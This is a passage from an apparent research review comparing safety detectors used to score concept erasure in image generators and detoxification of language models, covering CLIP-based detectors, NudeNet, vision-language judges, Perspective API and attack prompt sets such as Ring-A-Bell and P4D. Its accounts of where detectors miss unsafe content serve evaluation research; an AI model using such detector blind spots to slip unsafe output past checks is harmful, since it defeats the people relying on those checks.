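Friedrich and colleagues think the remaining unsafe outputs arise mostly because the generator can combine individually safe parts into unsafe pictures. For instance, a generator that has learned knives from kitchen scenes and blood from medical pictures might combine them to depict a stabbing. If that's right, no filter that judges training pictures one at a time can remove the problem, however accurate it is.

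They reach this explanation mainly by ruling out others. Stricter filtering left most of the unsafe outputs. The synthetic training pictures weren't the cause either, because a generator trained on 1.5 million real web images, also filtered by LlavaGuard, had a higher rate of unsafe outputs, 23.1%. A generator three times as large had almost the same rate as the original, 16.3%.

The team also tested whether the text encoder was responsible. They averaged the difference between its embeddings of unsafe and safe prompts to get an "unsafe direction", then removed that direction during generation. The flagged rate went from 15.6% to 16.8%, a difference within sampling error. This is weak evidence that the encoder contributes little, since Gonen and Goldberg found that gender bias in word embeddings largely survived the removal of one direction. Replacing the whole encoder with SafeCLIP cut the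 number of images LlavaGuard flagged by 42% with filtered data.

The results for individual categories support the composition theory better. Filtering reduced nudity in the outputs by 40%, more than any other category, but reduced violence by only 9%. Weapons made up 37.5% of the flagged training pictures, but removing them reduced unsafe weapon pictures by 22%. This makes sense if a generator needs training pictures of nudity to draw it well, but can learn weapons and people from harmless pictures and combine them in a harmful way. LlavaGuard's default policy, published by AIML-TUDA, allows pictures of weapons in legal and safe settings. It also allows artistic nudity without visible genitalia, so some pictures it counts as safe may already be close to what the filter was meant to remove.

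Further training on harmless pictures also made the generators less safe. The team fine-tuned each one on about 3,100 attractive pictures that none of the four judges had flagged. The 0% generator's rate rose from 16.6% to 25.3%. The set was small and curated, so hidden unsafe pictures seem an unlikely cause. Friedrich and colleagues suggest that the fine-tuning raised the measured rate by making the generator more capable and its pictures more realistic.

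Some of the flagged outputs may not be unsafe. LlavaGuard flagged 33.5% of the pictures from a 0% generator a quarter of the way through training, about twice the rate after full training, so it may be flagging some images because they are malformed. *ShieldGemma 2* (2025) tested LlavaGuard on Google's own benchmark and found that only 39.8% of the pictures it flagged for violence broke Google's policy, even when LlavaGuard was given that policy. LlavaGuard flagged about 1% of the pictures from harmless prompts, which suggests that false alarms are rare for ordinary pictures, but a prompt for gore could produce a harmless picture that looks gory.

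Nobody labelled the outputs by hand, so the experiment doesn't show how many flagged pictures were harmless or how many unsafe ones all four judges passed. Friedrich's team has released the generators, the pictures and the judges' verdicts to researchers, who could label a random sample of the pictures by hand. Labelling some of the training pictures that passed all four judges would also test the composition theory. If 1% of those were unsafe, a random sample of 1,000 would contain about ten unsafe pictures.

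## Image-erasure results scored by more than one detector

The filter in the last section was a classifier, so it had an obvious connection to the detector. But most methods that erase a concept from a trained image generator don't use a detector. If they share a blind spot with one, the most likely source is an encoder that both use, usually CLIP.

No published study of image erasure appears to have run the crossed experiment proposed earlier, which would vary the eraser's encoder and the detector's encoder separately. But several studies have scored the same images with more than one detector, and some of those detectors use CLIP while others don't. Their results allow the same rough test as for LlavaGuard's filter. If CLIP-based erasure leaves behind unwanted content that CLIP can't recognise, the percentage fall in unwanted images should be larger when measured with a CLIP-based detector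 than with an unrelated one.

### Where CLIP appears in these experiments

Stable Diffusion 1.4 passes every prompt through the text half of a CLIP model, ViT-L/14, so every method that erases a concept from the generator works with CLIP embeddings in some way. UCE edits the layers that receive the embedding. AdvUnlearn retrains the text encoder. SAFREE leaves the weights unchanged and removes the harmful component from the prompt's embedding. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* introduces EBSG, which uses both halves of CLIP. EBSG stores embeddings of unwanted words and example pictures, then uses them to decide when to intervene and which part of the image to steer towards something harmless.

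Several detectors use CLIP's image encoder. Q16 is built on ViT-L/14, the same model that EBSG uses. Stable Diffusion's Safety Checker, also based on CLIP, compares an image's embedding with those of a fixed list of unwanted concepts and blacks out the image if any is too similar. To detect objects, researchers often use CLIP itself as the classifier, as *Beyond Text Prompts* does with ViT-L/14.

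Some attacks use CLIP as well. Ring-A-Bell and MMA-Diffusion look for prompts by comparing CLIP text embeddings, while UnlearnDiffAtk and another attack, P4D, also use the generator. Relying on CLIP probably limits an attack less than it limits a detector. A prompt can affect the picture only through CLIP's text encoder, so the attack is at least searching the right space. It could still miss a prompt that produces the forbidden concept even though its embedding is very different from the concept's.

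NudeNet is a useful contrast because it is a separate network. The table below shows how recent studies combine these tools, including three studies not mentioned earlier in this report. *Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis for NSFW Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 erasure methods. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Saha, Saha and colleagues, 2025) tested the erasure of everyday objects. *Zero-Residual Concept Erasure via Progressive Alignment in Text-to-Image Model* (2025) introduced an eraser.

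| Study | Stable Diffusion version | Attacks or difficult prompts | Detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Komaei Koma and colleagues | 1.4 | Ring-A-Bell, UnlearnDiffAtk | NudeNet, Open-NSFW2, people |
| *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* | 1.4, 3 | Ring-A-Bell, MMA-Diffusion, UnlearnDiffAtk, P4D | Qwen3-VL, NudeNet, Q16 |
| *VisualErase* | 1.4 | Seven, including Ring-A-Bell, MMA-Diffusion and UnlearnDiffAtk | LlavaGuard combined with NudeNet; style and celebrity classifiers |
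| *Beyond Text Prompts* | 1.4, 1.5, 2.0 | UnlearnDiffAtk, P4D | NudeNet, CLIP, style classifier |
| Chen and colleagues | 1.4 | Ring-A-Bell | Visual question-answering model, NudeNet |
| Saha and colleagues | 1.4, 1.5, 2.1 | More specific and reworded prompts | CLIP, BLIP, Florence-2, Qwen2.5-VL |
| *Zero-Residual Concept Erasure via Progressive Alignment in Text-to-Image Model* | 1.4 | Prompts that imply nudity | CLIP, NudeNet |

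NudeNet is even more common than this suggests. *Erased but Recoverable* (2026) uses it with UnlearnDiffAtk and P4D, and *SACE* (2026) uses it on Infinity-8B, which isn't a diffusion model. Some researchers now add a second evaluator. *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (2026) does so because of NudeNet's possible biases and false positives, but still scores objects partly by CLIP similarity to the target. *Consistency-Preserving Concept Erasure via Unsafe-Safe Pairing and Directional Fisher-Weighted Adaptation* scores objects with ResNet-50, an ordinary image classifier, instead of CLIP. So a fault in NudeNet would affect much of the published evidence on nudity, while a fault in CLIP would mostly affect the evidence on objects and on harms such as violence.

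### Detector errors before any erasure

Knowing how often each detector is wrong on images from an unaltered generator helps in interpreting the scores after erasure. Chen's team had three experts label Stable Diffusion 1.4 images for nudity, violence and horror, then compared several classifiers' outputs with the majority label. Liu and colleagues, whose nudity results appear earlier, also tested detectors of parachutes and churches on generated images. The false alarm rates below were calculated from the accuracy and other scores that the two teams reported.

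| Target | Detector | Unwanted images missed | Other images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horror | CLIP, choosing among four labels | 52% | 15% |
| Horror | MHSC, a trained classifier on top of CLIP's image encoder | 84% | 3% |
| Horror | Visual question-answering model | 5% | 13% |
| Parachute | CLIP, choosing "parachute" or "bird" | 1% | 2% |
| Parachute | ResNet-50 | 30% | 0.1% |
| Church | CLIP, choosing "church" or "bird" | 1% | 0.2% |
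| Church | ResNet-50 | 24% | 0% |

CLIP was poor at detecting horror and almost perfect at detecting objects, partly because the tests differed. In the horror test, CLIP had to pick one label from nudity, violence, horror and safe, so it would miss the horror in a frightening picture that also contained nudity if it picked "nudity". In the object tests, it only had to tell a parachute or a church from a bird. That is easy with pictures from an unaltered generator, but after erasure a picture may contain neither object, and CLIP must still pick one. Low error rates before erasure therefore don't guarantee low error rates afterwards.

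Replacing CLIP with an unrelated detector also has a drawback. ResNet-50 missed between a quarter and a third of the parachutes and churches. If those misses are random, they won't distort the percentage fall, but the ResNet-50 count of remaining unwanted pictures will be too low.

Chen and colleagues chose the visual question-answering model to score the erasure methods. They found that two versions of ESD removed only 5% and 8% of unwanted images, compared with the drops of over 80% in nudity described at the start of this report. The detector probably isn't the main reason for the gap, because Chen's team told ESD to erase 14 things at once, from "nudity" to "exposed bone", and they suggest that it needs settings chosen for each concept. Comparing different detectors' scores across papers is therefore a poor way to study the detectors.

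### Everyday objects scored by four models

Saha and colleagues avoided this problem by giving the same images to four models. They applied six erasure methods to Stable Diffusion and generated 20,224 images from each altered model, using prompts such as "a small red metallic chair". CLIP classified the images by choosing among labels. The other three models, BLIP, Florence-2 and Qwen2.5-VL, can answer questions about pictures, and none uses OpenAI's CLIP weights.

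The table shows how often each model found the erased object when the prompt included it. The middle column shows the average across the six erasure methods.

| Detector | Original generator | After erasure | Percentage fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 92.7% | 29.0% | 68.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 92.0% | 28.9% | 68.6% |
| BLIP | 91.5% | 28.5% | 68.8% |
| Florence-2 | 92.4% | 28.2% | 69.5% |

The fall measured with CLIP was almost exactly average. It should have been the largest if CLIP-based erasure had left behind objects that CLIP tends to miss. Leakage measured with CLIP was slightly higher than the average of the other three detectors for four erasers (UCE, MACE, SPM and ESD) and slightly lower for RECE and AdvUnlearn. The last two differences were under half a percentage point, well within the reported variation.

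This comparison could have detected a fairly small effect. CLIP failed to find the object in about 7% of the original images. If the object was present in all of those images and the erasers removed none of them, detectors that could recognise the objects CLIP missed would have measured up to seven points more leakage than CLIP did. The other detectors instead measured slightly less leakage than CLIP on average.

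This is good evidence that CLIP doesn't overestimate the erasure of everyday objects. It doesn't rule out a shared blind spot for harmful content, because chairs and cars are among the things CLIP recognises best. The four models could also all miss the same distorted objects, and only human labels would reveal this.

### Q16 compared with a vision-language judge

Harmful content is a harder test. The EBSG team erased six harmful concepts from Stable Diffusion 1.4, one at a time, and scored the same images with Q16 and Qwen3-VL, a language model that takes images as input. They had Qwen3-VL classify each image as unrelated to the concept, safe, a partial violation or a full violation.

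The team first compared Qwen3-VL's labels with those of 20 people. On 328 images with at least three human votes, the model matched the majority label 62.2% of the time. Agreement rises to 82.6% if "safe" and "partial" are counted as one label, as they are in the team's main safety score. The remaining errors were mostly false alarms, which tend to make an eraser's percentage reduction in violations look too small. People labeled 34 images full violations, and the model agreed on 32 of them, but it also gave that label to 53 others.

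The next table compares Q16's flags with the judge's full violations. Each concept has 60 images, and the figures are averages of the per-concept results. The last two columns cover only violence and "shocking" content, for reasons explained below.

| Eraser | Q16, six concepts | Qwen3-VL, six concepts | Q16, violence and shocking | Qwen3-VL, violence and shocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.1% | 68.9% | 79.2% | 73.3% |
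| UCE | 65.0% | 51.9% | 74.2% | 70.8% |
| RECE | 45.3% | 30.3% | 39.2% | 40.0% |
| SLD, strongest setting | 36.1% | 26.1% | 42.5% | 39.2% |
| SAFREE | 27.5% | 48.3% | 20.0% | 20.8% |
| SAFREE + Safe Denoiser | 31.4% | 19.2% | 26.7% | 16.7% |
| SAFREE + SGF | 30.0% | 21.4% | 22.5% | 25.8% |
| EBSG | 30.8% | 13.9% | 18.3% | 4.2% |

The detectors rank the erasers very differently. Across all six concepts, SAFREE ranks first of ten erasers (the table omits three weaker settings of SLD) by Q16's count and eighth by the judge's. EBSG ranks third by Q16's count and clearly first by the judge's.

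For nine of the ten erasers, the percentage fall was smaller when measured by Q16 than by the judge, whereas a shared blind spot would make it larger. EBSG is the most informative case because it has the closest tie to its detector of any pair in the table, using the same CLIP model as Q16 to represent example pictures. A shared blind spot should therefore have especially inflated the fall measured by Q16 for EBSG, but that fall was 57%, compared with 80% for the judge.

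SAFREE is the exception, with a fall of 61% when measured by Q16 but only 30% when measured by the judge. The hypothesis predicts this gap because SAFREE edits CLIP text embeddings. However, the gap reverses when either Safe Denoiser or SGF is added to SAFREE, even though SAFREE's edits remain in place.

The judge's labels for SAFREE also look odd. It labeled only 2% of SAFREE's self-harm images as unrelated to self-harm, the same as for the unaltered generator, but 27% of those from the weakest setting of SLD, which should change images relatively little. The judge may therefore have graded SAFREE and the unaltered generator by a different standard from the rest.

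This problem largely doesn't affect the results for violence and shocking content, because the judge called few of those images unrelated for most methods. On these two concepts, SAFREE's fall is 75% when scored by Q16 and 72% when scored by the judge. The average falls across all ten erasers are 47% and 48%. With only 120 images for each eraser, a difference this small is not meaningful.

So there is little sign that Q16 makes CLIP-based erasure look better than it is. But Q16 flags inappropriate content in general, whereas the judge assessed one concept at a time. Q16 could still flag a gory picture that no longer shows self-harm, which would understate how much of the target concept erasure removed and could hide some leniency towards CLIP-based erasure. Tuning may also explain part of EBSG's advantage under the judge. The team chose EBSG's settings separately for each concept on small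 held-out sets, and if they used the judge's scores to choose, those scores would favour EBSG.

The team also used Q16 to choose the prompts. For each concept, they took the 60 prompts with the highest Q16 scores from I2P, a collection of prompts likely to produce inappropriate pictures. They generated new images for the unaltered model, so this selection doesn't necessarily exaggerate the fall after erasure, but it does fill the test with the kinds of content that Q16 recognises. Prompts that produce a kind of violence CLIP represents badly would rarely get high scores, so neither detector would have much chance to detect it. A shared blind spot can therefore enter an experiment through its prompts, even when the detector that scores the results is unrelated to the eraser.

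### Pictures with nobody in them

For nudity, the EBSG team compared Qwen3-VL with NudeNet. The results for 79 Ring-A-Bell prompts show that similar scores can hide very different outcomes. The last four rows show the judge's labels.

| Number of images | Original | RECE | SAFREE | SAFREE + SGF | EBSG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by NudeNet | 50 | 7 | 7 | 1 | 9 |
| Full nudity | 40 | 0 | 9 | 6 | 2 |
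| Partial exposure | 20 | 2 | 27 | 16 | 5 |
| Person fully covered | 16 | 41 | 39 | 51 | 71 |
| No person | 3 | 36 | 4 | 6 | 1 |

NudeNet flagged seven images each for RECE and SAFREE. If the judge's labels are right, at least five of the seven for RECE were false alarms, because only two of RECE's images showed any exposure. For SAFREE, NudeNet missed at least two of the nine fully nude images, and probably many of the partly exposed ones.

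RECE produced no full nudity, but 36 of its 79 images (45.6%) contained no person. The EBSG team counts such images as failures, because a user who asks for a picture of someone should still get a person. Scoring with NudeNet counts them as full successes, which makes RECE look more useful than it is. NudeNet's detections are still correct, since a picture with nobody in it contains no nudity. Leakage and usefulness need separate scores, but the main safety score here combines them.

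The judge can also label an image "no person" when the image is undamaged and clearly shows something else. In a separate experiment, the team added noise during generation to try to bring nudity back, then looked at every EBSG image that the judge had labeled unrelated. All were coherent pictures that no longer matched the request.

The team shows examples in which very strong steering turned the picture into noise and NudeNet classified it as safe. That classification is again correct about nudity, provided that nobody could recognise a body in the noise. It would be more worrying for safety if the damage made the detector miss nudity that a person could still see. Nobody has yet counted how often that happens after erasure.

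SAFREE combined with SGF provides the best evidence here of dangerous misses. This combination ranked first by NudeNet on all four sets of attack prompts, but EBSG ranked first on all four by the judge's safety score. On 151 P4D prompts, NudeNet flagged nine of the combination's images, while the judge labeled 39 as full nudity. If the judge's labels are correct, NudeNet missed at least 30 of those 39 images, or 77%. The two roughly agreed on the unaltered generator's images, of which NudeNet flagged 134 and the judge labeled 139 as full or partial exposure.

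This result fits the first part of the hypothesis, that the miss rate rises after an intervention. It isn't evidence about CLIP, because NudeNet doesn't use CLIP. SGF steers the generator away from a set of reference images, and those images might emphasise the same features NudeNet relies on. The counts alone can't show whether that explains the result.

Some of the other disagreements come from different definitions of nudity. The judge's instructions class a topless person wearing trousers as "partial", which the team's main score counts as safe. NudeNet would flag many such images even at the strict threshold the team used. For ESD on the P4D prompts, NudeNet flagged 69.5% of images, while the judge labelled 31.1% as full nudity and another 50.3% as partial. NudeNet therefore missed some real cases if partial exposure counts as nudity, and raised many false alarms if it doesn't.

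### A detector that also helped with the erasure

*VisualErase* used NudeNet in both the intervention and one of its evaluations. The researchers trained the generator on nude pictures, each paired with a copy that had clothing added, and used NudeNet to locate the areas to cover.

If that tie had created a shared blind spot, NudeNet should have been lenient. Instead, it raised the false alarms mentioned earlier, flagging 36 of 118 cases under UnlearnDiffAtk that all passed the researchers' stricter test. At 30.5%, NudeNet also gave VisualErase a worse score than three rival erasers: SalUn at 13.4%, AdvUnlearn at 23.2% and STEREO at 25.4%. The stricter test put all four at or below 0.7%. (The rates for some rivals fit a set of 142 cases, not 118, so the ranking is approximate.)

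The researchers' examples suggest why. VisualErase sometimes covers the body with clothes, but it can also produce a censorship-style blur. The blur hides the anatomy and leaves a body-shaped patch of skin colour that NudeNet still flags. In these examples, NudeNet also wrongly flags things such as men's torsos, armour and puppets.

The stricter test requires several signals to agree, which reduces false alarms but adds misses. LlavaGuard answers one question about visible anatomy and another about the whole picture. Both answers must pass a threshold, and unless the anatomy score is very high, NudeNet's confidence must also be high. On 83 labelled images, the test raised no false alarms and missed four of the 19 positives, or 21%. With so few positives, the true miss rate could plausibly be between 6% and 46%. The researchers also chose the thresholds using those same images, which probably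 makes the test look better than it is.

On ordinary nudity prompts, NudeNet flagged 94.1% of the unaltered generator's outputs, while the stricter test flagged only 35.6%. If the stricter test were right, most of NudeNet's flags would be false alarms. But Liu and colleagues found that NudeNet flagged only about 0.2% of harmless images from an unaltered Stable Diffusion model. They used different prompts and counted men's chests as nudity, which explains part of the discrepancy. Even so, the stricter test may be missing a good deal of real nudity, which makes its zero for VisualErase less reassuring.

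Other unrelated detectors besides NudeNet also raise false alarms after erasure. When the same researchers erased a celebrity's likeness, a celebrity classifier counted eight outputs as successful attacks, but the researchers inspected all eight and found no recognisable resemblance. When they erased the tench, a kind of fish, an ImageNet classifier kept labelling fishing scenes and pictures of other fish as tench. The researchers inspected only flagged images, so they couldn't have found any images the classifiers missed.

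Komaei Koma's team also used NudeNet both to help with the erasure and to score the results. NudeNet's scores were not clearly lenient in either study, but neither team optimised the final images directly against them, which would be a more severe test.

### Whether vision-language judges inherit CLIP's failures

Researchers are replacing Q16 and NudeNet with vision-language judges, which connect an image encoder to a language model. This helps with CLIP's blind spots only if the new judge can recognise things that CLIP can't, but many of these judges use CLIP or a similarly trained encoder. Qwen3-VL's encoder, for example, started from SigLIP 2, which is related to LlavaGuard's encoder.

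Tong, Liu and colleagues (2024) studied this problem in *Eyes Wide Shut?* using 150 pairs of pictures that look clearly different to people but have almost the same CLIP embedding, such as two pictures of a dog facing in opposite directions. They asked a question about each picture and counted a pair as correct only if both answers were right. People got 95.7% of pairs right, while GPT-4V, a leading vision-language model at the time, got 38.7%. Models built directly on CLIP tended to do poorly on the same kinds of visual detail as CLIP itself.

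So a vision-language judge can inherit CLIP's failures. The study is weaker evidence of how often this matters for safety, because the pairs were chosen because CLIP confuses them, the questions were about details such as direction and number, and current models are much stronger than those tested. Whether a person is clothed is usually more obvious than which way a dog is facing.

The horror results point the other way. Chen's team asked their visual question-answering model whether an image showed a given thing, using the same wording as VQAScore, a scoring method whose main model processes images with a CLIP encoder. If they used that model, the three detectors that missed 84%, 52% and 5% of the horror images all had CLIP encoders. CLIP would then have provided the information needed to detect horror, and the first two detectors would have used it badly. This would match Liu's results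 for nudity, where a simpler CLIP test missed far fewer nude images than Q16 did.

A vision-language model built on CLIP's image encoder can get more from a picture than CLIP itself does. CLIP normally compresses a picture into a single embedding, but the vision-language model usually receives one for each small patch of the picture, so it can use details that the single embedding leaves out. Its language model also learns how those details relate to a written question. Two detectors with the same encoder can therefore have quite different blind spots, and the encoder alone is a poor guide to which failures a judge will inherit.

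The EBSG paper also compared judges on 672 pairs of pictures, asking which picture in each pair was safer. Excluding ties, CLIP was right 33.3% of the time, worse than guessing. This may be because CLIP scores how well a picture matches a prompt, and an unsafe picture can match an unsafe prompt well. LLaVA-1.5, which uses a CLIP encoder, scored 60.7%. InternVL, which has a separately developed encoder, scored 60.0%, so avoiding CLIP brought no obvious advantage. GPT-4o scored 100% and Qwen3-VL 94.7%, but both often declared a tie. Counting ties as errors, their scores were 35.3% and 41.8%.

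These tests compare different pictures and judges without any erasure, so they can't show whether a judge becomes worse at recognising what a CLIP-based eraser leaves behind. The EBSG team's human-labelled images could provide a first answer. They come in roughly equal numbers from the unaltered generator, SAFREE and EBSG, and anyone with access to them could run Q16 on them and calculate its miss rate before and after each erasure. But people found only 34 full violations among the 328 images, or about 11 per generator if evenly spread, which is too few for a firm result. Measuring each miss rate to within about ten percentage points would take roughly 100 violations per generator.

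## Human labels for text that classifiers have scored

Researchers have collected thousands of human labels for text that language models wrote after an intervention or under attack. The two largest sets in this section mostly reveal false alarms. Many of the outputs that classifiers still flag are harmless, so the systems look less safe than they are. But both teams concentrated on high-scoring outputs, where false alarms occur, and hidden leakage would be among the low-scoring ones.

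### A data filter that also kept the score

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, tested three ways to make a language model with 1.4 billion parameters less toxic. The first was to filter its training data with Perspective API, which gives each text a score from 0 to 1, meant as the probability that the text is toxic. The team deleted every document that scored above a threshold and trained a new model on the rest. They chose Perspective for the filter because it best matched the automatic evaluation, which also used Perspective.

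The second method filtered the model's outputs. The model wrote up to four continuations of a prompt, and the filter returned the first that scored below 0.01, or the lowest-scoring one if none did. To avoid using Perspective for both filtering and evaluation, the team trained a separate classifier for the filter from BERT on Civil Comments, a collection of online comments. The two classifiers' labels were still not independent, because Jigsaw, the Google unit that runs Perspective, had also organised the labelling of Civil Comments. The third method, PPLM, steers the model as it writes, using a small toxicity classifier trained on the model's internal representations.

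The table shows how often at least one of 25 continuations of a prompt scored above 0.5 on Perspective.

| Intervention | Training documents kept | Toxic prompts | Harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 87% | 44% |
| Data filter, threshold 0.2 | 85% | 63% | 28% |
| Data filter, threshold 0.1 | 57% | 56% | 20% |
| Data filter, threshold 0.05 | 22% | 41% | 17% |
| BERT output filter | 100% | 31% | 5% |
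| Data filter at 0.05 and BERT output filter | 22% | 8% | 1% |
| All three methods | 22% | 8% | 1% |

The thresholds were very strict. The strictest filter discarded 78% of the original documents, though only 0.6% of them scored 0.5 or more. The model trained on the remaining documents predicted ordinary text about as well as a model less than a third of its size trained on unfiltered data.

### What people made of the remaining flags

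Welbl and colleagues gave annotators 300 continuations from each system, and at least three people rated each one. The average human and Perspective scores fell together, so the interventions did reduce toxicity.

The two disagreed about the highest-scoring texts. After strong filtering, most of the continuations that scored above 0.75 on Perspective were harmless according to the annotators. The share of false alarms grew as the team made the filter stricter or combined methods. (With all three methods together, only three of the sampled texts scored in the top quarter of the range, so that result means little.)

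Many of the false alarms mentioned a minority group. Among continuations scoring above 0.5, the share containing the word "gay" was 4.1% for the unfiltered model and 30.2% for the model with the strictest data filter. The share containing "muslim" rose from 3.9% to 11.7%. As a rough check, one researcher read 50 continuations and judged 32% to be false alarms, 34% toxic and 34% unclear.

The paper prints seven high-scoring examples from the model with both filters, including some stranger false alarms, such as a description of a beer (0.90) and an advertisement for a music course (0.95). Five of the seven contain a word, such as "spiciness" or "spiccato", that begins with the letters of an ethnic slur. This may be why Perspective gave them high scores.

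As toxic text becomes rarer, false alarms can come to outnumber correct flags even if the classifier's error rates stay the same. Suppose a classifier flags 80% of toxic texts and 1% of harmless ones. If 1,000 of 10,000 outputs are toxic, it flags 800 of them and 90 harmless ones. If filtering leaves only 50 toxic outputs in 10,000, it flags 40 of them and about 100 harmless ones, so 71% of its flags are wrong. The number of flags falls by 84%, while the number of toxic outputs falls by 95%. A shared blind spot would instead make the number of flags fall by more than the number of toxic outputs.

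A smaller comparison also suggests that Perspective overstated the toxicity that remained after filtering. Welbl's team prompted the models with tweets in African-American English and in English associated with white Americans. After the strictest data filter, Perspective flagged at least one continuation for 22% of the African-American English prompts and 14% of the others. Annotators gave texts from the two groups average toxicity scores of 0.02 and 0.04 respectively, a difference well within the margin of error for 100 texts each.

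### Whether the filtering classifier lost more accuracy

Welbl and colleagues filtered with two classifiers and compared both classifiers' scores with human ratings, so their appendix allows a rough test of the hypothesis. If a filter leaves in the texts that its own classifier misjudges, filtering should reduce that classifier's correlation with human ratings more than the other classifier's.

| Intervention | BERT and people | Perspective and people |
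|---|---|---|
| None | 0.59 | 0.49 |
| Data filter (Perspective), threshold 0.2 | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| Data filter (Perspective), threshold 0.1 | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| Data filter (Perspective), threshold 0.05 | 0.54 | 0.30 |
| Output filter (BERT) | 0.62 | 0.35 |
| Data filter at 0.05 and output filter | 0.43 | 0.17 |
| PPLM | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| All three methods | 0.60 | 0.49 |

The results for Perspective's data filter fit the prediction at thresholds of 0.1 and 0.05, where Perspective's correlation fell by about 0.2 and BERT's by 0.07 or less. At 0.2, BERT's fell slightly more than Perspective's. The output filter is the clearest exception to the prediction, because BERT did the filtering and its correlation rose slightly, while Perspective's fell by 0.14. With about 300 texts per row, differences of up to roughly 0.13 between rows could be due to chance.

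Perspective therefore tended to lose more than BERT, whichever classifier did the filtering. The sampling may explain this, because the team deliberately included texts with high Perspective scores, and most of those left after filtering were Perspective's false alarms. Unless the correlations are weighted to correct for this, the sampling would lower Perspective's more than BERT's in every filtered row. So the table is weak evidence either way, though slightly stronger against the hypothesis than for it.

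The correlations within narrower ranges of scores are more useful, because texts that Perspective wrongly scores as clean would fall in the lowest range. Among texts scoring below 0.25, the correlation between Perspective's scores and human labels rose after the strictest data filter, from 0.32 to 0.59 for toxic prompts and from 0.28 to 0.38 for harmless ones. Among texts scoring above 0.75, it fell from 0.65 to 0.13 for toxic prompts and from −0.11 to −0.33 for harmless ones. The disagreement was therefore mostly about texts that Perspective flagged, although each of these figures comes from few texts.

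### How far the field relied on Perspective

*Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviews 241 papers that used or studied the Perspective API. Researchers used it to filter training data in 29 of these papers and to evaluate language models in 61. The review's main criticism is that using the same tool to filter the data and grade the resulting model is circular, because the tool's errors go unseen in both steps.

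Welbl's results suggest that Hartmann and colleagues' circularity argument is too strong for false alarms, which became more prominent after filtering. The argument is more convincing for misses. If Perspective gives a hateful text a low score, the text stays in the training data, and if a model learns to write similar text, that text will also get a low score. Perspective also can't detect what the filter removed unnecessarily. After filtering, Welbl's models became worse at predicting text in general, and the loss was largest for text about or by marginalised groups. Hartmann and colleagues' position paper relies on qualitative evidence and doesn't measure how many toxic outputs Perspective missed because of this circularity.

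Jigsaw also retrained Perspective without giving users fixed versions. Hartmann's team cite a 2023 study that used a later version of Perspective to rescore RealToxicityPrompts, the web text collection from which Welbl's team took their prompts. About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic, and only 232 changed the other way. Rescoring also changed the ranking of 37 language models on another benchmark. A researcher who compared a new model's scores with an older model's published scores could therefore have mistaken a change in Perspective for the effect of an intervention.

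As of early December 2026, Perspective is still running, but Jigsaw stopped accepting requests for access or larger quotas in February and won't help users migrate. After 31 December, nobody will be able to use Perspective to rescore old outputs or test new ones. Hartmann and colleagues have archived scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, so developers of a new classifier can at least compare it with Perspective on those texts.

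Switching to Detoxify, the best-known open alternative, won't remove the shared labels, because its developers trained it on data from three Jigsaw competitions. Hartmann's team point out that it therefore inherits Jigsaw's idea of toxicity.

### Optimising the score that serves as the metric

Optimising outputs directly against a detector is a more severe test, similar to over-optimising a reward model. Saglam and Kalogerias (2026) do this with Perspective in *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything*. Their method, TIDE, slightly changes the prompt's embeddings in several random ways, scores each resulting continuation with Perspective, and moves the embeddings in the direction that lowers the score. It stops once the score is below 0.5.

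The evaluation of TIDE also uses Perspective, mainly on 1,199 difficult prompts. The main measures are the highest score among three continuations, averaged over prompts, and the share of prompts with at least one continuation scoring above 0.5. For GPT-2 Large, that share fell from 63.9% to 0.3%. A low share is almost guaranteed because TIDE keeps changing the embeddings until it gets a score below 0.5.

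Saglam and Kalogerias recognise this advantage and rescore the same continuations with Detoxify. The table compares TIDE with RAD, which steers the model with a learned reward, at settings where the two produced similarly fluent text. Scores are average maximum toxicity, and the percentages show how much lower TIDE's score is than RAD's.

| Model | Perspective: TIDE, RAD | TIDE's lead | Detoxify: TIDE, RAD | TIDE's lead |
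|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.184, 0.194 | 5% | 0.123, 0.127 | 3% |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.144, 0.275 | 48% | 0.091, 0.237 | 62% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.151, 0.206 | 27% | 0.112, 0.145 | 23% |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.156, 0.209 | 25% | 0.114, 0.121 | 6% |

TIDE's lead shrinks for three of the models and grows for one. TIDE seems to have gained a substantial advantage from optimising the metric only on GPT-2. On that model, 0.3% of prompts had a flagged continuation with TIDE, against 12.0% with RAD, a 40-fold difference, but TIDE's average maximum toxicity according to Detoxify was only 6% lower. Researchers who optimise up to a threshold should therefore avoid reporting success at that threshold with the same classifier.

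The overall reduction held up better. The unaltered models had similar scores on both classifiers, so TIDE seems to have reduced toxicity at least as much by Detoxify's scores as by Perspective's. This is fairly good evidence that TIDE did more than exploit quirks of Perspective. But the reduction could still partly reflect mistakes that both classifiers learned from Jigsaw's labels, and nobody labelled the outputs by hand.

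Other recent studies separate the two roles to different degrees:

- *Text Detoxification* (2025) trains one toxicity classifier for the reward and measures success with another, trained on Jigsaw data.
- *UniDetox* (2025) uses Detoxify as its main measure and Perspective as a second one, so both measures still rest on Jigsaw's labels.
- *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) trains a model against *probes*, small classifiers that read its internal representations. It checks the result with probes trained on other data and with probes retrained from scratch on the altered model, as well as with an ordinary toxicity classifier. The retrained probes serve the same purpose as Elazar and Goldberg's new classifier.

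*On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification* (2026) is better designed to find hidden leakage, because two annotators labelled every output in the comparison, whether or not the classifier had flagged it. The intervention, DINM, edited the weights of Qwen2-7B.

| Unsafe outputs, before and after editing | Safety classifier | People |
|---|---|---|
| English | 84 → 7 | 88 → 3 |
| Chinese | 86 → 5 | 90 → 3 |

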